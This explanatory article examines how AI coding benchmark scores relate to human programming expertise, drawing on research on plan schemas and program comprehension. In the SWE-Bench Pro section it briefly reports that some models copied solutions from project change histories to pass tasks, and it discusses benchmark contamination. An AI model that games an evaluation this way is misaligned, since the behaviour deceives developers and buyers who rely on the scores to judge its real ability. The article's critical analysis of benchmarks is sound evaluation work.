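# AI coding evaluations and the structure of human programming expertise

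## How AI coding scores are compared with human programmers

AI coding evaluations test how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write and repair software. AI companies publish the results when they release a model, buyers use them to choose tools, and researchers use them to forecast how soon AI might take over parts of programming work. The results are often stated in human terms, such as the share of tasks once solved by professionals that a model can solve, its rank against human contestants, or the number of hours an engineer would need to do the same work. Psychologists have studied human programmers since the 1970s and have found that their expertise consists of several separate skills. Experts remember patterns for common pieces of code, know how to read unfamiliar programs, have strategies for finding errors, and build up knowledge of a particular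 project, which can take years. How well a score in human terms reflects all of these skills depends on what the tests contain.

### One task, from bug report to hidden tests

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the best-known one, *SWE-bench* (2023), from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

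One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks each username against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings are acceptable. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, meaning letters, digits and a few punctuation marks from the start of the name (`^`) to its end (`$`). Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, and named the module that needed the change. The developer who fixed the bug found that `^` was already safe and replaced only `$`, on two lines.

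A model attempting this task receives Grosse's report and a copy of Django from before the repair. It now works as a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code in repeated steps. It might search the project for "UsernameValidator", open the file, change the pattern, run a short script to check whether Django now rejects the bad name, and submit its edits. Software called a harness or scaffold gives the model its tools and returns the results.

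A grading program then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Two of them, which survive in Debian's *test_validators.py*, try a list of bad usernames that includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. Both fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The grader also reruns tests that passed before, such as a check that Django refuses short passwords, in case the agent broke something. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. The grader doesn't compare the agent's edit with Django's own, so Grosse's slightly different pattern would have received full credit.

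The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the submitted code meets the benchmark's acceptance criteria. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, had a pass rate of 1.96%. It had none of an agent's tools. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its change in one go. Tools make a large difference even with a strong model. In *Position* (2026), Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. That spread is as wide as the gap between model generations. A pass rate therefore measures a model and a harness together, although headlines attribute it to the model.

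### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair. To pass one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, an agent had to reproduce, word for word, a warning message that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. The company had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded any task in which even one of the three found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consisted of 500 of the remaining tasks.

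Most SWE-bench Verified tasks were small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI report that 87% were bug fixes and that nearly half came from Django. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. OpenAI did not collect a human baseline, meaning the results of people who attempt the same tasks under stated conditions, and it expected that a typical engineer would fail to solve some of them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Some of these estimates were much too low, but four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale.

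Verified became the standard figure in model announcements. The best score rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% about a year later, but reached only 80.9% over the next six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six reviewers on each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, compared with the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. Some tests were too narrow. For one task from pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair under any other name fails. Other tests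 covered more than the task described. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one of them.

The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the identification number of the Django username task and asked for the rest. The model recited the issue and the accepted change, including the new pattern and the line numbers. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve fairly, and in one case its written reasoning drew on Django's later release notes. Such output proves that a model has seen the material, but not how much this raised its score. OpenAI considered the damage serious enough that it stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

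OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew it in July with an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and human engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249. Some tasks made models fail unfairly because the tests were too strict, or because the prompt left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Others had tests that covered too little and accepted incomplete fixes. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench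 Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks could not be solved as stated.

The best pass rate on the public tasks had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, only 70% were sound, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Lenient tests can explain some of those passes. Models may also have memorized solutions or copied them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

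### Three ways to put a score in human terms

The simplest comparison with people is the share of professional tasks that a model solves. On SWE-Bench Pro, a current example, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These scores allow only a loose comparison. Each task was originally solved by a developer, but often after a long exchange with the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The scores don't measure how a different engineer would do with only the issue text and the code.

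Programming contests supply the missing human baseline, because a model can be ranked or rated among human contestants. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming competition for school students, drew nearly 400 participants in August 2026, and the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system had the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the students. This baseline is demanding but narrow, because contestants design algorithms and implement them from scratch, with no large existing program to read and no colleagues to satisfy.

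The remaining approach measures tasks by how long they take people. METR times people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls this length the model's time horizon and puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the start of that year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

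In late 2026, the strongest AI systems match or beat good human programmers on many well-specified tasks with checkable answers, but they do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index.

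### What a score measures

Designers of psychological tests distinguish a score from the construct, the ability they want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to nine current benchmarks and draws on two standard ways a test can fail.

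A test can omit part of the ability it is meant to measure, a problem called construct underrepresentation. Only 9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were requests for new features and 4% were reorganisations of existing code, so a high score was weak evidence of skill at either. Berndt and colleagues add that passing tests may show that an agent can implement a change, but not that it can work out requirements, design a system, review code or maintain it. Some newer benchmarks cover more of the ability, including FrontierCode, whose criteria come from the projects' own maintainers.

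A score can also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured, which specialists call construct-irrelevant variance. Contamination is one source, and luck in guessing the name `get_annotation` is another. The harness is also a source if the evaluation is meant to measure the skill of the model alone.

The username task has both problems on a small scale. Grosse's report named the module and supplied a working replacement, so the agent had no fault to find or diagnose, and a model that remembered the change hardly needed the report. Gorinova and colleagues cite a count in which about a third of successful SWE-bench repairs had the solution in the issue text, and they treat this as a weakness. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. Whether it is a weakness depends on what the task is meant to measure. The username task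 is a fair sample of the tickets that developers receive, but it is close to worthless as a test of whether a model can diagnose a fault.

### From a score to a forecast

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a bug-handling team around the model. Had a job applicant fixed 350 real bugs in large projects, the director could reasonably have assumed a good deal about the applicant's other skills. The case against extending the same assumption to a model has four steps:

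1. Human programming expertise has distinct parts. Recognising a familiar pattern in code is one skill, and tracking down an error in a strange program is another.
2. Benchmarks test some of these parts more than others. Small, clearly described repairs with automatic tests are easy to collect and grade, so they dominate.
3. In people the parts tend to go together, since the same years of practice build most of them. Models learn in a different way, and their skills may come apart.
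4. A score scaled to human performance can therefore mislead, both about work that nobody tested and about what models will be able to do later.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If coding skills rose and fell together in models as they do in people, a benchmark that overweighted some skills would do little harm, because scores on those skills would predict the rest. Some evidence suggests that they don't. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, a study from the programming-tools company JetBrains, tested public models that others had tuned for SWE-bench. The models were given different work in Django, the project that supplies nearly half of Verified. They had to write a method from its description, finish a half-written one, and restore a corrupted one. They also attempted contest-style problems. No tuned model improved on all four kinds of task, and scores fell more often than they rose. This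 shows that coding skills in models can change separately, but not how much they do so in the best models, because the study covered open models much weaker than the leaders of late 2026 and tuning for a single benchmark is an extreme case.

The length of the tasks that leading models can finish has been doubling every few months. Extending this trend to predict when models could do a month or a year of an engineer's work assumes that the untested skills in that work will improve along with the tested ones. Those untested skills include reading unfamiliar code, tracing faults that nobody has described, and deciding which changes a project should accept.

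## Plan schemas, the stored patterns of expert programmers

A plan schema is a stored pattern of code that achieves a common goal. One of the simplest keeps a running total. In Python it might look like this:

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

The variable `total` starts at zero, and the loop adds each price to it in turn. An experienced programmer recognises the pattern without working through it, and can reuse it to add up rainfall or votes by changing the names.

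Psychologists took the idea of schemas from research on how people understand stories. Someone who reads that a friend ate at a restaurant assumes that the friend also ordered and paid, because restaurant visits usually go that way. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) describes a schema for code as a set of slots with usual values. The schema for a counter has slots for its purpose (counting how often something happens), its starting value (0), its update (add 1), its type (a whole number) and its setting (a loop). A programmer who has seen two or three of these values can guess the others.

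Knowing a schema differs from knowing a language's syntax, the rules for what counts as valid code. Python would also accept `total = 5` on the first line, and a programmer expects a zero there only because of the schema. Knowing a schema also differs from knowing an algorithm, a procedure for solving a problem that can be stated in full, such as a method for sorting a list. Programmers can have schemas for algorithms, but a schema also includes habits that the algorithm doesn't specify, such as calling a counter `i`.

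A memorized program is narrower than a schema because it is one particular text. In the case of the Django username bug, a model with a schema for making a pattern match only at the very end of a string could fix that kind of mistake in any project. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced Django's own change, which showed only that it had stored that one fix.

### Recall of normal and scrambled programs

The first evidence for stored patterns came from chess. After a glance at a position from a real game, strong players can replace far more of the pieces from memory than weak players. The usual explanation is chunking, in which experts group several items into one familiar unit so they have fewer things to remember. In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) tested whether programmers do the same with code.

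The researchers recruited 24 beginners, 23 intermediates who had just finished a first course in ALGOL W, and six experts who taught it. Half of each group studied a working 31-line program, and the other half studied the same lines in random order. Everyone had two minutes to study the lines and three minutes to write down as much as they could remember, and repeated this five times.

More skilled programmers recalled more of the working program. Judging from the line-by-line results for the last attempt, experts recalled about 18 lines on average, intermediates 13 and beginners 7. Experts recalled only about half as much of the scrambled program and did not differ significantly from beginners, so better memory alone doesn't explain their advantage. The lines they recalled also fit the chunking explanation. Every expert and 83% of the intermediates, but none of the beginners, remembered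 the line that opened a standard loop for reading in a table of numbers.

Only three experts saw each version, so the exact figures are unreliable. The overall pattern is more secure, because Shneiderman had also found in 1976 that experts lost their advantage when programs were disordered. The expert programmers' advantage grew with each attempt, whereas in chess most of it appears at the first glance. This suggests that the experts needed time to work out what the program did before their knowledge could help them.

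In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues tried to identify the chunks by having 22 people learn 21 of ALGOL W's special words, such as IF, THEN and WHILE, and recite them 25 times. Words that a person always recited together counted as a chunk. Beginners grouped words by first letter or length, or strung them into phrases such as "true is real then false". Experts grouped them by their use in programs, and the experts' groupings closely resembled one another.

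Adelson found a similar difference with whole lines of code. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, recounts that Adelson showed people 16 lines in random order without telling them that the lines came from three programs. Experts put the programs back together when they recalled the lines, while novices grouped lines with the same grammatical form. Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, concluded that novices represent how a program works and experts represent what it does.

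If experts attend to what a program does, they might lose track of how it does it. Adelson tested this in 1984 with eight short programs. Before seeing each program, people studied a flowchart that showed either what the program did or how it worked. They then answered a question about one or the other, such as whether the program draws a field that is wider than it is long, or which border it fills in first. Experts were more accurate than novices on both kinds of question when the flowchart matched the question, but novices were more accurate on one kind when it did not.

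Adelson's explanation was that experts have learned to ignore low-level details. If so, novices should do better than experts on questions about a program's inner workings, but according to Davies's summary, they did better on questions about its results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expert habits can hurt performance than of exactly which kinds of questions they make harder.

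### Programs that break the expected pattern

Recall experiments show that experts group code into meaningful units, but not what those units contain. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know both plans, their term for plan schemas, and rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans into programs. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect its purpose.

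They tested the proposal by taking short programs, removing a line and asking novice and advanced programmers to fill the gap. Nobody was told what the programs were for. One of them, in simplified form, looked like this:

```text
repeat 10 times:
    ____________
    if num < 0 then num = -num
    print num and its square root
```

The missing line reads in a number. We can tell this because the line below the gap makes negative numbers positive before the program takes a square root. That check makes sense only if the numbers come from outside the program and could be negative.

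The second version was identical except for an extra line at the top, `num = 0`. The program still gives the same results, because the number read in replaces the zero. But a variable that starts at zero usually goes up by calculation, as a counter does, so the extra line suggests an answer like `num = num + 1`. A careful reader can rule this out, because a counter that starts at zero and only goes up never becomes negative, so the check would be unnecessary.

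The advanced programmers filled in 61% of the gaps correctly and the novices 48%. The advanced group did better only on the programs that followed the usual patterns, and no better than the novices on the altered ones. Détienne adds that, as the theory predicts, the advanced programmers' mistakes tended to be the lines that the usual pattern called for. In a follow-up, Soloway and Ehrlich showed experts complete programs three times and asked them to reproduce the programs word for word. The experts recalled the key lines earlier when the program followed the standard plans.

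Détienne's own experiments showed these expectations forming. Experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and said what they thought would come next. When they saw a whole-number variable called `I`, they guessed that it was a counter and that a loop would follow. When other programmers recalled code they had read, they sometimes replaced it with something more typical. One remembered the usual `while` loop where the program had a `repeat` loop.

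The same expectations can lead programmers to miss mistakes. In one of Détienne's debugging experiments, experts overlooked errors where they strongly expected a particular value, because they didn't check that it was there. Détienne thinks this is more likely when people read their own code, since they already know what they meant to write.

### The dispute over Pascal and BASIC

If plans are general knowledge about programming, they should help experts in any language. Most early experiments used Pascal or something close to it. In 1988 Gilmore and Green asked experienced programmers to find errors in Pascal and in BASIC, a simpler language then popular with non-specialists. In some programs they used colour to mark the lines that belonged to the same plan. The colours helped the Pascal programmers find errors that involved plans, but didn't help the BASIC programmers.

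Gilmore and Green attributed their findings to differences in how clearly languages show the purpose of each line. Readers can see that purpose fairly easily in Pascal. BASIC programs look more alike, so readers instead follow the order in which the lines run. On this view, plans depend partly on the language and cannot be the universal deep structure of a programming problem.

Davies noticed that training, rather than language, might explain Gilmore and Green's result. Their BASIC programmers studied engineering, while their Pascal programmers studied computer science and had probably learned to design programs before writing them. To separate the two factors, Davies tested 72 students with at least 18 months' experience of BASIC, half of whom had taken a course in program design. The students looked for errors in BASIC programs that calculate average rainfall. Some errors were slips such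 as a wrong operator, some sent the program to the wrong line, and some broke a plan, for instance by updating the wrong variable.

The two groups found and corrected almost the same share of errors, 56% and 54%. But the students with design training did better on errors that broke a plan, and benefited more from coloured plans, while the others did better on the remaining errors. So BASIC programmers can use plans, contrary to the idea that the language prevents it. The result also counts against Soloway and Ehrlich's view that plans are the core of expertise, because half the students debugged equally well without relying on them.

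In a second experiment, Davies tested 48 students twice, five months apart, with one group taking a design course in between. Before the course, the groups recalled similar numbers of key lines. Afterwards, the trained group recalled more from a program that followed standard plans, although the groups did equally well on a separate debugging test. The course was optional, so the students who chose it may have differed in other ways, but the change over time makes training the most likely cause.

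Davies also objected that earlier researchers explained expertise by the possession of plans and then measured expertise by how well people recalled or produced plans, so the explanation could hardly fail. Davies used debugging scores as a separate measure, and plans mattered less there.

The 56% and 54% scores are a small human example of the problem with coding benchmarks. The two groups had different strengths, but a pass rate pooled across all tasks would have made them look equal. Only a breakdown by type of error showed the difference.

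### Which findings would apply to a machine

Some of these results depend on the limits of working memory, the information people can hold in mind at once, most clearly in McKeithen and colleagues' recall task. Chunking helps people in that task because two minutes is too short to learn 31 separate lines. A language model given the program as input can consult every line while it answers. It could copy out the scrambled version about as easily as the working one, so the test would reveal nothing about its schemas.

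Human experts also work around the limit. Davies's later experiments suggest that part of becoming an expert is learning to use the screen as extra memory, writing down pieces of a program and returning to them.

Other findings reflect the everyday habit of picking something up and then dealing with it. A standard Pascal loop often forces the opposite order. The program reads the first number before the loop starts, and inside the loop it processes that number and then reads the next one. Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich found in 1983 that this order caused many errors, and that people wrote correct programs more often in a version of Pascal that let them read each number and then process it inside the loop. A machine has no such everyday experience, though one trained on human code may learn people's mistakes.

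The main difficulty in the missing-line task is working out what the programmer was trying to do. Memory matters less, because the program is short and stays in view. The programmer's goal isn't stated in the code, so a human or machine needs some knowledge of what programmers usually do to infer it.

There is still a serious case that machines can do without schemas. A computer can follow a program line by line without losing its place, and a coding agent can run it. People may need stored patterns only because tracing every line is slow and tiring. Osborn makes the related point in *AI Didn't Make Programming Easier. It Just Made It Differently Difficult* that the hard part for people who work with AI is now judging whether the result makes sense, because coding assistants supply the syntax and routine code that programmers used to recall. If recall is easy for machines, a theory built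 around the limits of human recall may describe them badly.

Tracing shows what a program does, but finding a mistake also requires knowing what the program should do. PROUST, a system that Johnson and Soloway built in the 1980s to find errors in students' programs, shows how plans can provide that knowledge. Using a description of the assignment and a library of plans, it searched for a combination of plans that matched the student's code. When the match was imperfect, it searched a list of common mistakes for any that could explain the difference.

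Davies reports PROUST's results on 206 solutions to one assignment. PROUST completely matched 167 of them and found 94% of their errors. It matched another 31 only in part and found 37% of the errors in those. The partly matched programs were probably more unusual, which would have made their errors harder to find by any method. Even so, PROUST depended on knowledge of how programmers usually reach a goal, although it didn't have the limits of human memory.

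### How expectations can mislead a model

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, including code. This training rewards predicting the usual continuation, which is close to what the missing-line task measures in people. It could also lead models to make the experts' mistake of supplying the usual line where the program needs an unusual one.

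Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023). They began Python programs with a line that swapped the names of two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`. After that swap, a programmer had to write `print` to get the length of a list and `len` to display text. The models tended to continue with the usual names, which were now wrong, and some larger models were more confident in the mistake than smaller ones.

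In the same year, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues tested models on an altered version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The models did much worse than in ordinary Python, both at predicting what programs would do and at writing new ones, even though the instructions explained the change.

These models were far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results can't show how often the problem occurs now. The results do partly answer the objection about memory, because the line that swapped the names was in the models' input the whole time. The models didn't have to recall it, but the usual meanings of the names still influenced their output more.

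A gentler test replaces informative names with neutral ones, such as `total` with `v1`. This is a behaviour-preserving rewriting, which changes a program's text but not its results. If a model does worse afterwards, it was relying on the names. That alone doesn't mean it lacks the schema, because people also use names as clues, and should be able to under one of Soloway and Ehrlich's rules of discourse. A model that still recognises a running total under neutral names has a more general grasp of the pattern.

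### A familiar pattern with one line changed

The hardest case for a reader with strong expectations is a program that looks standard and departs from the standard in one place:

```python
largest = numbers[0]
for n in numbers:
    if n < largest:
        largest = n
print(largest)
```

This is the usual way to find the largest number in a list, except that the third line has `<` where the pattern has `>`. Given the list 4, 9, 2, the program starts with 4, skips 9 because it is not smaller, replaces 4 with 2, and prints 2. Someone who recognises the pattern and stops reading will answer 9.

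The wrong answer, 9, is more informative about whether a reader has a schema than the right answer, 2. A reader with no schema has little reason to say 9, apart from the variable's name, and neutral names would remove that clue. A reader who says 2 may have noticed the departure from the pattern, or may have followed each step without recognising any pattern.

Good programmers both recognise the pattern and check it. Détienne and Soloway found in 1988 that experts often ran programs that calculated an average in their heads, even if the code followed the usual plans. The experts seemed to know from experience that a counter inside a loop can cause trouble. A coding agent can check more reliably by running the program. When the agent has that tool, an evaluation question tests whether it checks, and any drop in its score without the tool would show how much it had depended on it.

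### Telling a schema from a remembered solution

A single program can't show how a model reached its answer, but a set of related programs can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a model has to predict the output of three programs: one that has been on the internet for years, a newly written one that uses the same pattern, and a copy of the new one with one line changed. The table shows what to expect from three ways of answering.

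| How the model answers | Published program | New program, same pattern | New program, one line changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the published program | Right | No help | No help |
| Recognises the pattern and doesn't check | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Follows the code line by line | Right | Right | Right |

A model can get everything right by tracing a program line by line, so correct answers don't show that it has the schema. Soloway and Ehrlich's missing-line task avoids this problem because the model can't trace a line that has been removed. If a model correctly fills in the missing lines of new programs that follow a pattern, it has some general knowledge of the pattern. If it then fails on the altered versions, it applies that knowledge without checking the rest of the code.

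None of the benchmarks described so far contains sets like these. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro use published repairs and grade each one pass or fail, with no newly written counterpart for comparison. The problems at the International Olympiad in Informatics are new each year, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact solutions. But a correct answer could come from a stored technique or from fresh reasoning, and would get the same score either way.

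Examining the finished code more closely might not help much in telling experts from novices. In *Investigating Expert and Novice Programming Differences on Problems of Varying Complexity*, Vorobeva, Carim Bacor and Kelly (2024) had 12 novices and seven experts write Python programs while thinking aloud. The tasks included averaging rainfall figures and counting votes. Most of the final programs in both groups resembled the standard solution, so the researchers also analysed what people said and the order in which they wrote their code. A benchmark that grades only the final program uses neither of these sources of evidence.

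## Understanding unfamiliar code

A plan schema helps a programmer recognise a few familiar lines, but professionals often have to change programs of many thousands of lines that somebody else wrote. Researchers use the term program comprehension for working out what existing code does, how and why. In a field study published in 2018, Xia and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and estimated that comprehension took about 58% of their time. They inferred what each developer was doing from this activity, so the figure is approximate.

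SWE-bench and its successors test comprehension only indirectly, because an agent gets credit for a finished change regardless of how much of the project it understood.

### How people read a program

Suppose a programmer finds this function in a company's invoicing software:

```python
def pick(days):
    for i in range(len(days)):
        for j in range(len(days) - 1):
            if days[j] > days[j + 1]:
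                days[j], days[j + 1] = days[j + 1], days[j]
    return days[:3]
```

The list `days` holds the number of days until each unpaid invoice is due. The fifth line swaps two neighbouring numbers, and `days[:3]` means the first three items in the list.

Brooks argued in 1983 that experts read from the top down. They start with a guess about what the code is for and look for evidence. Someone who knows that the company's home page shows the most urgent invoices may guess from the name `pick` that this function chooses them, probably by sorting the invoices by due date. The programmer looks for signs of sorting and finds a swap inside two loops. The swap is a beacon, a feature that signals what a piece of code does. The programmer can skip most of the detail and just check that `>` puts the smallest numbers first. Wiedenbeck found in 1986 that experienced programmers remembered the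 swap in a sorting program much better than its other lines, while novices did not.

A programmer who doesn't know what the function is for has to work from the bottom up. The `if` statement compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them when the larger one comes first, so one run of the inner loop carries the largest number to the end of the list. The outer loop repeats this until the whole list is in ascending order, and the last line returns the three smallest numbers. The programmer connects the numbers to invoices only after working this out, and then concludes that the function finds the three nearest deadlines. In 1987, Pennington tested 80 professional programmers and found that they tended to understand the order in which a program's steps run before they understood its purpose.

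In practice, programmers switch between guessing what code is for and working it out from the lines themselves. A programmer who has guessed that `pick` sorts a list will stop at the last line, because it keeps only three of the numbers and sorting would keep them all. The reason for keeping three isn't in the function, so the programmer might search for the code that calls `pick`, discover that the home page has room for three invoices, and go back to the function with a better idea of its purpose. Letovsky described this cycle of questions and guesses in 1987, after listening to professional programmers think aloud while they changed an existing program. In the 1990s, von Mayrhauser and Vans saw the same switching among engineers who maintained industrial software of at least 40,000 lines. In their model, a reader can move between the two approaches at any point.

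Researchers have added little to these accounts since. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, write that efforts to build a general theory had largely stalled by the end of the 1990s. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) likewise describes a field in decline, with scattered results. The accounts are good descriptions of what readers do, but they can't predict how well a particular person will understand a particular program.

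### Reading everything, or only what the task needs

A programmer also has to decide how much to read before changing anything. In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Littman and colleagues (1987) videotaped ten experienced programmers as they added a feature to a personnel database, a Fortran program of about 250 lines. Five of them read systematically, tracing how data moved through the whole program before they changed it. The other five read as needed, looking only at the parts that seemed relevant to the new feature. All five systematic readers produced a working change. None of the as-needed readers did, and they had missed ways in which separate parts of the program affected each other.

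However, the programmers chose their own strategies, so those who read systematically may simply have been more careful people. Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas also found an advantage for systematic readers in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*. Among students maintaining an unfamiliar Java application, those who read systematically were more likely to get their changes right.

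A programmer can read all of a 250-line program but can't realistically read several million lines. Researchers later observed engineers working on very large systems and found that the same engineer used both strategies, depending on the goal.

### Output, purpose and the effects of a change

"Understanding" a function like `pick` can mean at least three things, and someone can manage one of them without the others.

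One ability is predicting output. Given the list 9, 2, 7, 4, the function returns 2, 4, 7. A reader can find this by following the loops mechanically, without learning that the numbers are deadlines. CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, tests this ability.

Explaining the function's purpose means saying that it finds the most urgent invoices and returns three because the page has room for three. Some of that information is outside the function. The closest test of this skill is in SWE Atlas, a Scale AI benchmark that includes questions about whole projects.

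Foreseeing the effects of a change is a further skill. A reader could predict every output of `pick` correctly and still miss what happens if a colleague replaces its body with the single line `return sorted(days)[:3]`. The new version returns the same three numbers as the old one for every possible list, but the old version also rearranged the caller's own list, and the new one does not. If code elsewhere takes the last item in that list as the most distant deadline, it used to get 9 and now gets 4.

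None of the benchmarks discussed here tests such a prediction directly. The closest is another part of SWE Atlas, with 70 tasks in which an agent must reorganise code without changing what it does. The result is checked with the project's own tests and some hidden ones. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models would pass 60 to 80% of these tasks if only the tests counted. The actual scores are much lower, at most 48.6%, largely because models left the reorganisation half finished, for example by not deleting old code. Avoiding damage was therefore the easier part, and it requires less foresight than it seems to, because an agent can make a change, run the existing tests, and repair whatever broke.

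### Predicting what a program will return

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one task, models predict what a function returns for a given input. In the other, they find an input that would produce a given output. Code Llama, a language model, wrote the functions, and a filter removed any that needed hard arithmetic or long computation. The researchers thought a good programmer could solve each one in a minute or so without notes, but they gave no human baseline.

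One function strips every "a" from the end of a piece of text, then every "e" from the end of what is left. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing, because the text ends in "e". The second step removes both e's and leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which the function would return if the steps ran in the opposite order.

GPT-4, the best model of the time, predicted 81% of outputs and 75% of inputs when it wrote out its reasoning first. Code Llama 34B, an open model, predicted 46% and 50%. Scores have since come close to the maximum. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of running programs, predicted 94.0% of outputs. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) measured 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*

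Spiess and colleagues then gave 684 of the functions ten new inputs each. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and got all ten right for only 56% of the functions. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing its results, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 95%. We would expect a model that had memorised answers to do sharply worse as soon as the published questions changed, but the study doesn't establish that memorisation caused GPT-5.2's drop. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that not all language models have this problem.

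Both models did worse when the new input made the program crash. Gemini named the right error 49% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 15%. The standard prompt asks for a return value, which may have encouraged them to invent one.

Functions of 13 lines also require little record-keeping. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a harder test built from 371 programs, including contest programs and textbook algorithms. Each program runs on two inputs, one that takes few steps and one that takes many. Models must predict the final output of both runs, as well as the values of some variables partway through the longer run and just after its main loop. For one program, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, 5 and 1,002 characters long. One task is to predict the values of three variables after 501 rounds of the loop on the longer string.

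The models tested had no tools, so they couldn't run the code. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly predicted 93.0% of outputs on short runs and 77.0% on long ones. It correctly answered 65.5% of questions about the middle of the loop and 63.5% of those about its end. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46% on short runs and 8% on questions about the middle of the loop.

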